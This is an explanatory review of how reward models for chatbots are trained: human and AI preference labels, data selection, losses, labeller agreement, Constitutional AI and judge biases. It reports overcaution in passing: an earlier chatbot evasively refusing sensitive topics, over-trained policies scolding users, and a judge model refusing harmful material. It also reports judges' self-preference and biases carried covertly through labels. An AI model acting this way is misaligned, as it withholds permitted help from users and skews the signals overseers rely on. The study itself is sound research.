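*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes reward models that the AI company Anthropic trained for a general chatbot. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Before training on the comparisons collected for the chatbot, they trained on other comparisons. This added stage, called preference model pretraining, came from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues.

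Crowdworkers held conversations with the company's models and saw two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so the other reply was the better one for training. They could also indicate how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

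The data came in three rounds:

1. An initial chatbot produced the replies for 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harmfulness.
2. The team used best-of-n, usually with n = 16, and a reward model trained on the first round. This round added 52,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 2,000 of harmfulness.
3. Policies trained with RLHF wrote the replies, and the team updated these policies and their reward models about once a week for five weeks. This round added 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness.

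Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both replies in a pair scored highly. Good replies are harder to tell apart, and the early data contained few of them. In later rounds, better policies produced more good replies, and crowdworkers preferred the chatbots trained with the new data. The crowdworkers probably improved during the project too, which complicates the comparison, but the team also ran a controlled experiment with the amount of data held fixed.

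The researchers also checked whether the gap between two replies' scores predicted how often people would prefer the higher-scoring one. A two-point gap, for example, should mean that people prefer it 88% of the time. Reward models trained only on helpfulness matched the predicted rates very closely. Those trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident: people agreed with their rankings more often than the scores implied. These checks used replies similar to the training data, and the scores became much less reliable when the team trained policies to reach far higher scores.

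In Bai and colleagues' design, conversations improved when people chose the more helpful reply but got worse when they chose the more harmful one. The reward model's training data therefore contained few examples of a conversation recovering from a harmful request. The researchers believe this made it harder to train a chatbot that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have people choose the better reply throughout.

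### The Skywork-Reward recipe

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, published a complete recipe that uses only public data, and researchers were still training on their dataset in 2026. It contains about 82,000 preference pairs from four sources:

| Source | Pairs | Basis for the preference label |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM, an existing reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
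| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Human judgements |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Human judgements |

Humans supplied 17% of the labels, and another reward model supplied 73%. Language models wrote all the questions and answers in Magpie. OffsetBias pairs good answers with rejected ones that look well written but contain particular errors, to counter biases such as favouring longer answers. HelpSteer2 uses human ratings of helpfulness. WildGuardMix contains harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised to mislead a chatbot, and the better answer is the one that refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one.

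Magpie supplied 93% of the roughly 378,000 pairs in the original sources. Each Magpie question came with five answers, and the highest-scoring became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Liu and colleagues rated each pair by the average of its two ArmoRM scores. They kept the top 30% of mathematics pairs, the top 30% of coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. About half of the selected Magpie pairs are about mathematics.

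During this work they noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model (Llama is Meta's family of open models) higher than answers from much larger models. They suspected a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 or 0.05 from the scores of pairs written by the weaker models. This changed which pairs they kept, but ArmoRM still determined which answer in each pair counted as better.

An early version of the reward model already did well on the straightforward requests in WildGuardMix, so the team dropped them. Adding all the disguised requests damaged the model's general judgement by more than it improved safety. The team then kept only the disguised requests that the earlier version had ranked correctly, which improved safety with almost no damage to general judgement. This may be because, under the loss function, pairs that a model already ranks correctly change it less during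 training.

The team started from two existing chatbots, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. It gave each a reward head with random initial weights and trained it for two epochs with 128 pairs per update, or about 1,280 updates in total. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the Llama model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the Gemma model, and it fell gradually during training.

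### Better data or more data

Liu and colleagues compared their selection with the unfiltered 378,000 pairs and with another group's collection of 700,000 pairs. They used RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures accuracy on pairs of answers about chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Another group's 700,000 pairs | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| All 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
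| Selected 82,000 pairs | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using different sources, although the researchers summarise the result as quality over quantity. The change of sources added 4.9 points for Llama and 4.5 for Gemma. Filtering those sources added another 0.7 and 1.2 points while keeping only about a fifth of the data.

RewardBench's maintainers then found that about 5,000 prompts in the dataset might overlap with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues removed them, leaving 77,000 pairs, and retrained. The scores rose to 93.1 for Llama and 94.3 for Gemma, even though training on test questions normally inflates a score. Further filtering raised Gemma's score to 96.3, and adding more selected pairs raised it to 96.8. They did not release these versions at the time, partly because they could not tell whether the models had improved or had merely been fitted to the benchmark.

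*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 leading open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve results on newer benchmarks. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same starting model or very similar training data.

For the second version, the team collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained on 26 million of them, selected in two stages. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled a larger set, with similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the larger set and tested it on the human-checked pairs. They then retrieved new pairs similar to the tested ones for labelling, taking more when the model gave the correct answer a lower probability: eight at 0.5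 or less, four at 0.6 and one at 0.9. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

The second stage used no further human labour. The best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked pairs helped to sort the remaining tens of millions of pairs. Pairs whose existing label matched a high-confidence prediction from the best model went straight into the dataset. This makes selection practical at this scale, but it could preserve mistakes that the reward model and the original labels share.

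The resulting eight reward models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and use the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The largest one built on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, averages 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 71.2 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 2024. It scores slightly lower than the Gemma model on the original RewardBench, at 93.7 against 94.3. The seven benchmarks include *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor on which it scores 78.2 against 75.3. The newer reward models also start from newer language models, so data cannot explain the whole gain, but the team's experiments indicate that both the amount of data and its selection contributed.

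Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering usually made their reward models less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help. Their data came from trained labellers working on one task, so most of what they removed was probably informative. The Skywork team started with a mixture of mostly machine-written data of uneven quality, so there was more to gain from filtering it.

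### Margins and other losses

The plain loss falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected scores widens, but it sets no minimum gap. Some developers add one, called a margin. With a hinge loss, for example, a pair contributes max(0, m − (r_chosen − r_rejected)), so it no longer contributes to the gradient once the gap exceeds the margin m. Focal loss keeps the Bradley–Terry form but gives even less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

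In the 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the Gemma model with eight losses. Plain Bradley–Terry had the highest RewardBench average, at 93.8, followed closely by focal loss at 93.6 and hinge loss at 93.3. Differences this small may not hold in other settings. A loss that required every gap to be close to the same fixed size scored somewhat lower, at 92.3. In the 2025 paper, likewise, none of the Gemma reward models with modified losses beat the original on average across benchmarks.

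One alternative, which trained the model to classify each answer separately as chosen or rejected, did much worse. This is close to what Sun and colleagues propose as a substitute for the Bradley–Terry loss. Its average was 87.6, mainly because its score on ordinary chat fell from 95.8 to 74.9, although it did best on safety. A likely reason for the drop is that this loss requires scores to be comparable across questions. If a question raises both answers' scores equally, the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change, but this loss penalizes the rejected answer's higher score. This is one experiment with one model, so it is evidence against the substitute but doesn't rule it out.

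### Epochs and starting models

Ouyang and colleagues found that training for more than one epoch quickly made their reward model worse on held-out data, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Stiennon and colleagues also used one epoch, as did Bai and colleagues in most cases. More recent recipes often use two or three:

| Recipe | Pairs per epoch | Epochs | Learning rate | Pairs per update |
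|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 6.7B | about 65,000 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | about 82,000 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 |
| Christian and colleagues, 2B and 3B | about 77,000 | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3B and 8B | about 77,000 | 3 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 |

The last two recipes use the cleaned Skywork data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) trained only a small set of added weights, making about 9,600 updates in two epochs. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made only about 450 updates in three epochs because each update covered far more pairs.

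The number of epochs is a poor measure of how much a reward model trains on each text. Most Skywork questions have only one pair of answers, so two epochs use each answer twice. In an InstructGPT ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so shuffling the pairs uses it eight times in a single epoch. This may partly explain why a second epoch seems less harmful in the newer recipes, but they also differ in their data, starting models and learning rates.

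The choice of starting model can matter more than the InstructGPT results imply, since Ouyang and colleagues compared closely related versions of GPT-3. Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on the same pairs with the same settings, and the resulting reward models still ranked words about values differently. Their rankings became similar on the two kinds of values tested only after training on roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

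### How often labellers agree

Labellers often disagree about which answer is better, which limits how accurate a reward model can be. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. For summaries, labellers agreed 72% of the time, and even the researchers agreed among themselves on only 73% of one set of comparisons. Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations and gave them more freedom to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Those crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time.

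The highest accuracy a reward model can reach depends on how labellers' disagreement is spread across pairs, so it can't be calculated from their agreement rate alone. Suppose that on every pair, each labeller has an 84% chance of choosing the more popular answer. Two labellers then agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, but a reward model that always picks the popular answer matches 84% of the labels. If labellers instead all agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, two labellers still agree 73% of the time, but no reward model can match more than 73% of the labels on average.

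Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models predict the preferences of labellers outside the training data. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new group and 72.4% for the labellers in the training data, so most of what the reward models learned was not specific to individual labellers. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test does not measure how well the reward models would predict the public's preferences.

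Collecting several labels for each pair reduces the noise. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair, because this let them cover three times as many pairs with the same effort.

More labels do not help when labellers make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. In a later test on a question about how US presidential elections work, the reward models scored a detailed, confident answer with subtle errors much higher than an admission of not knowing. People had written both answers, while the training data contained only machine-written ones, so the unfamiliar style may also have affected the scores.

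## Using a model's judgements in place of human labels

A reward model learns from preference pairs, and the loss doesn't require a person to have labelled them. Developers can show a language model the same question and two answers that a contractor would see, ask which is better, and train on its choice. When some or all of the labels come from a model, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the change as replacing a person's probability of preferring an answer with a model's. The network, the reward head and the Bradley–Terry loss can stay the same, but the features the network learns from AI labels may differ.

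### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to train a harmless chatbot without human labels of harmfulness, though people still supplied all the labels for helpfulness. Anthropic's earlier chatbot often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. Correcting this with human labels would have meant collecting new comparisons. The researchers instead wrote a constitution, a list of principles in plain English, and used language models to apply it. They also wanted the aims of training to be readable, since nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of separate labels.

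The team first tested whether language models could recognise the better of two answers. On 438 test pairs, larger models chose correctly more often, and reasoning step by step before choosing improved their accuracy further. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Training has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. In the supervised stage, a chatbot trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer, criticises its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. In one example, the chatbot is asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It first recommends an app, then calls the idea an invasion of privacy in its rewritten answer. The team collected four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each of 182,831 prompts, of which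 people wrote 42,496 and a language model wrote the rest. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts. The rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals, although the criticisms were often inaccurate. For large models, leaving out the criticisms made little difference.

### From a multiple-choice question to a soft label

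The fine-tuned model is the starting policy for reinforcement learning, and it also writes the answers for the reward model's training data. Each harmlessness label takes four steps:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt designed to provoke harm.
2. The system draws one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
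3. Another language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". A few worked examples come before all this.
4. The system reads the log-probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)", and converts them into two probabilities that sum to 1.

Suppose the log-probabilities are −1.2 for (A) and −0.5 for (B). The probabilities are then 0.30 and 0.61, and the remaining 0.09 is the probability of other continuations. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives A a label of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.61) = 0.33 and B a label of 0.67. These are soft labels, whereas a hard label would record only that B won.

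The reward model's loss on this pair is

loss = −[ 0.33 log σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.67 log σ(r_B − r_A) ],

which is the formula Christiano and colleagues used for video clips, with 0.33 and 0.67 as the preference weights. Its gradient with respect to the gap r_A − r_B is σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.33. The gradient reaches zero when B scores 0.7 points more than A, which is exactly the difference between the two log-probabilities. A hard label sets no such stopping point. A soft label therefore tells the reward model how far apart two scores should be, as well as which should be higher.

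Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. They suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices it rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. Drawing a new principle for each comparison also made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout. The reward model's input includes only the conversation and the answer, not the principle, so it has to learn a single score that fits all 16 principles as well as possible.

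The final dataset had 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people, so AI supplied 57% of the labels. The team trained one reward model on the mixture and then ran reinforcement learning as before.

### Why reasoning made the labels overconfident

The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. They used the helpful chatbot for this because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. But the reasoning usually ended by naming one of the options, which pushed that option's probability close to 1. A probability read at that point mostly reflects what the model has just written, so it is a poor measure of how likely the chosen answer is to be better.

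Sampling several lines of reasoning for each pair and averaging the results would restore some of the uncertainty, but it would take more compute. Bai and colleagues instead clamped the probabilities, raising anything below 0.4 to 0.4 and lowering anything above 0.6 to 0.6. This shrinks the target gap between the two scores, which is 4.6 points for a label of 0.99, 1.4 for a label of 0.8, and only 0.4 for a label of 0.6. Clamping to between 0.2 and 0.8 improved the results slightly, and the tighter limits improved them further. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

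Clamping loses information, because nearly certain and fairly certain labels both end up at 0.6. It may help partly by making the differences in reward smaller, so that the KL penalty restrains the policy more.

### Results and over-training

Crowdworkers made about 18,000 comparisons between 24 versions of the chatbots in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the chatbots trained with AI harmlessness labels more harmless than those trained with human ones. The chatbots trained with AI labels were almost never evasive. AI labels made after reasoning led to slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful behaviour than those made without it.

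These results do not isolate the effect of the labels. The crowdworkers in the final test had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were harmless, but those who labelled the older human data did not. The chatbots trained on AI labels also started from the model fine-tuned on rewritten answers, while the others started from a pretrained model.

Too much training made some policies scold users or add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to provocative prompts. The team rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy and over-reactive answers, and this seemed to help. With human labels, such a change would have required new instructions and a new round of labelling.

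### RLAIF against RLHF in 2023

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels directly, which the Constitutional AI experiments had not done. They took existing human-labelled datasets of summaries, helpful conversations and harmless conversations, and had a language model label the same pairs. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and one policy on each reward model. The labeller was the largest version of PaLM 2, a Google model family, and the reward models and policies started from the smallest. They computed each label from the labeller's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2", much as Bai and colleagues had done with "(A)" and "(B)".

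People then ranked the policies' answers. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, so the researchers also estimated what the results would have been at equal length:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful conversation | Helpful, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels beat starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
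| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Neither kind of label had a statistically significant advantage on these two tasks. For harmless conversation, people rated each answer separately. They judged 88% of answers harmless from the model trained with AI labels, 76% from the model trained with human labels and 64% from the starting model.

The reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than those trained on AI labels. Their accuracy was 79.3% versus 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% versus 67.8% for helpfulness, and 72.1% versus 69.7% for harmlessness. The test favours human labels, because the held-out preferences come from the same kind of labeller as the human training data. The policies trained with these reward models did not show the same gap.

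Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training a reward model on human and AI labels together did no better than training it on human labels alone. Larger labelling models agreed with people more often. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 agreed with them 78.0% of the time and the smallest 62.7%. Even so, a policy trained on the smallest model's labels beat the starting model 68% of the time.

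They also tested a version with no reward model. A language model rates a single answer from 1 to 10, and the system averages the ten possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. If the model puts a probability of 0.2 on a 6, 0.5 on a 7 and 0.3 on an 8, the score is 7.1. The system then rescales the score to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward. In summarisation, with the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge in both cases, people preferred the policy trained this way to one trained through a reward model 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that a reward model loses some information when it learns to imitate the labels, and that it goes out of date as the policy changes.

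Direct scoring requires running the language model on every answer during training. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong judges that reason before answering generalize better to unfamiliar inputs than ordinary reward models do, but take much more compute to run. A separate reward model is therefore still attractive, because the judge labels each pair only once and a network that takes less compute does the scoring from then on.

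### Comparisons since 2025

AI labellers have improved since PaLM 2, but their agreement with people still depends on how they are asked. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compares two ways of labelling with a language model, using 1,000 human-labelled pairs per task. With the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, scoring each answer separately and picking the higher score agreed with people on 79% of summaries, 74% of helpfulness pairs and 82% of harmlessness pairs. Asking the same model to compare the two answers gave 73%, 68% and 60%. Part of the gap may come from the order of the answers. If the model picks whichever answer comes first, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, which this test counts as 50%. Harmful material triggered the safety training of Llama 3, an earlier version, and it gave so many invalid judgements that the paper omits those results.

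Differences in price affect the comparison between human and machine-made labels more than differences in accuracy do. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave the two kinds of preference data equal budgets. They priced a human comparison at $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers, and a machine-made one at about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $100 buys 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 machine-made ones. The team trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and had a language model judge how often their answers beat reference answers.

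At every budget up to $1,000, the machine-made data did at least as well as any human source. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars, and performance then levelled off or fell. One model's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 88% to 79% at $1,000. HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons from NVIDIA, became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best machine-made result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never matched machine-made data, and the Llama model reached 59% with the former and 72% with the latter.

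The human data looks better when judged by the number of comparisons instead of by cost. The 10,000 human comparisons cost $13,000, while about 98,000 machine-made ones cost $1,000. For two of the three models, the smaller human set gave better results on helpfulness than any amount of machine-made data the team tried, so the advantage of machine-made data there was its price. On summaries, machine-made data was both better and cheaper.

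The experiment compares whole datasets, which differ in more than their labels. A small language model wrote the conversations in the machine-made sets, and another model labelled them. The team also trained its policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. A language model judged the results, although on a sample of 50 comparisons per task it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

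Human data varied in quality too. One dataset took its preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and policies trained on it ended up worse than the models were before that training. Comment scores reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, so human labels can measure something other than helpfulness.

Reward models trained on careful human labels remain competitive. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on just over 40,000 human-labelled samples. Their best results were 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. The largest Qwen3 reward model in the second Skywork series, trained on 26 million pairs that nearly all lacked human labels, scores 82.6% and 73.4% on the same benchmarks. The teams' methods differ in many ways besides the labels, but using the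 small human dataset was clearly not a great disadvantage.

### What developers say about current practice

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the constitution for its chatbot Claude, a list of separate principles, with a long document that explains the company's reasons. Anthropic now thinks models generalise better from explanations than from rules alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes this as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. Such rankings could train a reward model, but Anthropic does not say in the announcement whether it uses them this way, or what share of its preference labels now comes from people.

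For the second series of Skywork reward models, Liu and colleagues used a small set of human-checked pairs to guide and test the labelling by language models. For each pair that needed an AI label, they combined judgements from several models and randomised the order of the answers. They report that removing either the human labels or the human-guided AI labels made the results worse.

The Skywork method differs from the mixtures that failed in the other experiments. Lee and colleagues pooled human and AI labels. Banerjee and colleagues split a budget between human and machine-made data, and on average no split beat the better source alone. In the Skywork method, AI labels far outnumber human ones, but the method uses the human labels to guide and check the AI labelling instead of just adding them to the pool. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that developers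 now use the same AI judges to test models and grade answers against rubrics, as well as to produce preference labels.

### Position bias and self-preference

An AI labeller's choice can depend on which answer it reads first. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. In these cases, the largest nearly always chose the summary shown first, while the smallest nearly always chose the one shown second.

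Lee and colleagues reduced position bias by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities. Suppose that without this bias a labeller would give answer A a probability of 0.60, but appearing first adds one point to an answer's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other answer's). The labeller then gives A 0.80 when it comes first and 0.36 when it comes second. The average is 0.58, which still favours A by nearly the right amount. If the bias always adds the same amount, averaging never reverses a preference, though it pulls the label towards one half.

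Position bias is also less harmful to a reward model than it looks. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't learn to prefer a position. If the judging model sees the answers in random order, its bias only adds noise to the labels.

Self-preference, a labeller's tendency to favour its own writing, is harder to remove because the reward model can learn it from the text. If the labels favour the labeller's style, the reward model's scores will too. *UDA* (2025) compares how several models rate their own answers with how other judges rate them. On one public benchmark the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than the other judges did. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists possible causes, including models' ability to recognise their own writing, and tries to reduce the bias by changing the style of the answers and the data used to train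 the judge.

Self-preference matters more when the two answers in a pair come from different models, as in many public datasets, because it can then decide the label directly. In Constitutional AI, one model wrote both answers, so a general preference for its writing would have favoured neither, though the labeller could still prefer the answer more typical of that model. Combining labels from several models reduces the influence of any one of them.

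### Errors that the labeller and the policy share

If the labeller and the policy were trained on similar text, they may have learned the same falsehoods, and the labeller will then approve the policy's mistakes. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) summarises a common view that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not reduce bias. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, the labeller voted 32 times on each helpfulness pair, and on average 92% of the votes agreed with the majority. They note that this consistency does not show that the labels match human preferences.

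"Low bias" is too generous to people, however, as the Anthropic crowdworkers' liking for replies with broken web links shows.

Lee and colleagues' results also count against the strongest version of the worry. In one test of direct scoring, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, yet people preferred the trained policy's helpful answers 66% of the time. A model can evidently recognise some answers that are better than those it usually writes. When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details where the policy trained on AI labels did not, but a check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy. These tests covered everyday tasks that human raters could judge, so they provide little evidence about errors that the raters would also miss.

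Labels can also pass on biases in ways that are hard to see. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that a judge with an irrelevant preference could shift a policy towards that preference through labels alone, even when the labelled texts were only strings of numbers. The effect was uneven, and the researchers built the labels to carry the preference, so ordinary labelling may transmit much less.

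The usual remedy is to keep some human labels as a check. The 2026 statistical review describes methods for combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data, and notes that many systems still rely on some human supervision. Lee and colleagues think trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

### Who chooses the principles

Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes. Under one principle, the judging model picks the response most like what a peaceful, ethical and wise person such as Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say. A handful of researchers, rather than a large group of crowdworkers, thus set the standard for 182,831 labels. The researchers said that a wider group should rewrite such principles in future, and that the principles should vary with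 where and how people use the model.

*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* defends the use of a constitution on the grounds that every chatbot has governing principles and a constitution makes them visible. Researchers choose the principles in a constitution, but they also influence human labels by choosing the labellers and writing their instructions. Publishing the principles at least lets outsiders see and dispute them.

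The written principles only partly explain the labels, though. When a principle favors the "less harmful" answer, the label depends on what the feedback model treats as harmful, which depends on its earlier training. Sixteen short principles cannot by themselves determine the outcome of 182,831 comparisons, so most of the detail in the labels must come from the model that applies the principles.

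*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for labels: extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence about what is right or wanted, and carrying the authority of the people who give them. Writing a constitution extends the designers' judgement. If labels are supposed to carry the authority of the public, replacing the labellers with a model removes the people who held that authority, however closely the model's choices match theirs. Anthropic sought comments on its 2026 constitution from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but such consultation leaves the final decision with the company. In inverse constitutional AI, a language model reads human preference labels and extracts the principles that seem to lie behind them. These principles are based on what labellers chose, although the model still determines how those choices are put into words.

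## Reward models with several scores, written judgements or no separate network

A reward model that outputs a single score doesn't show why an answer received it. Researchers have to run tests or look inside the network to find out whether the answer scored well for its accuracy or its length. Some developers have therefore built reward models that rate several qualities separately, or that write out a judgement before giving a verdict. Others have dropped the separate network and compute a reward from the policy's own probabilities, mainly to make training simpler. Each design changes how easily a person can tell why an answer received its score.

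### Nineteen ratings and a gate

ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled most of the first Skywork dataset, gives each answer 19 ratings and combines them. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out that preference pairs discard information, because ratings of 5 and 1 produce the same label as ratings of 3 and 2, so they trained ArmoRM on the ratings themselves.

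The 19 objectives come from eight datasets and include helpfulness, honesty, safety, verbosity and the readability of code. The team rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1. It kept objectives with similar names separate because different judges had rated them. For example, 200 people in the US rated helpfulness in one dataset, and GPT-4 rated it in another.

The network starts as an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B. A linear layer with 19 outputs replaces the reward head, so the predicted rating for objective i is r_i = w_i · h, where h is the final hidden state and w_i is the layer's weight vector for that objective. The team fitted this layer by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, and left the layers below it unchanged.

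A second, small network called the gate reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. It returns 19 weights g_i, none of them negative, which sum to 1. The final score is

R(x, y) = Σ g_i(x) · r′_i(x, y), with r′_i = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity.

The subtraction was needed because most of the ratings rose with verbosity. The team chose each λ_i so that the corrected rating was uncorrelated with verbosity on one reference dataset. It then trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs from ten datasets.

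Suppose there were only three objectives, with these weights and corrected ratings:

| Objective | Weight, risky request | Weight, maths question | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Correctness | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

For the risky request, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.78. Under the maths weights, the same ratings would give A 0.77 and B 0.63. B's lead of 0.38 on the risky request splits exactly into a gain of 0.49 from safety and losses of 0.10 from helpfulness and 0.01 from correctness.

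ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it started from. The largest gains were on difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3). The gate trained on preference data that the original model may not have seen, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from having several scores.

A reader can see which ratings produced ArmoRM's score and how much weight the gate gave to safety, for example, but not how the network arrived at each rating or why the gate assigned that weight. The "honesty" rating is the combination of numbers in the hidden state that best predicts GPT-4's honesty ratings, so it could partly reflect a modest tone. For any one prompt the weights are fixed, and the score depends on one direction in the final hidden state. That direction changes from prompt to prompt, so, as Nadaf notes, ArmoRM has no single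 reward direction across prompts.

### Judges that write before they decide

A generative reward model keeps the language model's vocabulary output layer and writes its judgement as text. A program then extracts the final verdict, such as the letter of the better answer or a rating out of 10. Developers can train the model with reinforcement learning by rewarding it for correct verdicts.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ask the judge to classify the task first. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. For chat, it writes criteria, gives them weights, justifies them and then evaluates the answers. In training, the judge first learns to imitate about 8,700 judgements from stronger models. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not, whatever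 reasons it gives.

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 85.8 on RewardBench, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5. Telling the judge to write criteria then raised the score to 90.1, asking it to classify the task raised it to 90.8, and adding the imitation stage raised it to 91.4. The written criteria account for a small part of the gain, but reasoning as a whole matters more. When two judges were trained on the same 9,000 or so examples, the one that learned to write reasoning averaged 79.2 across three benchmarks, and the one that learned to give only the verdict averaged 76.6.

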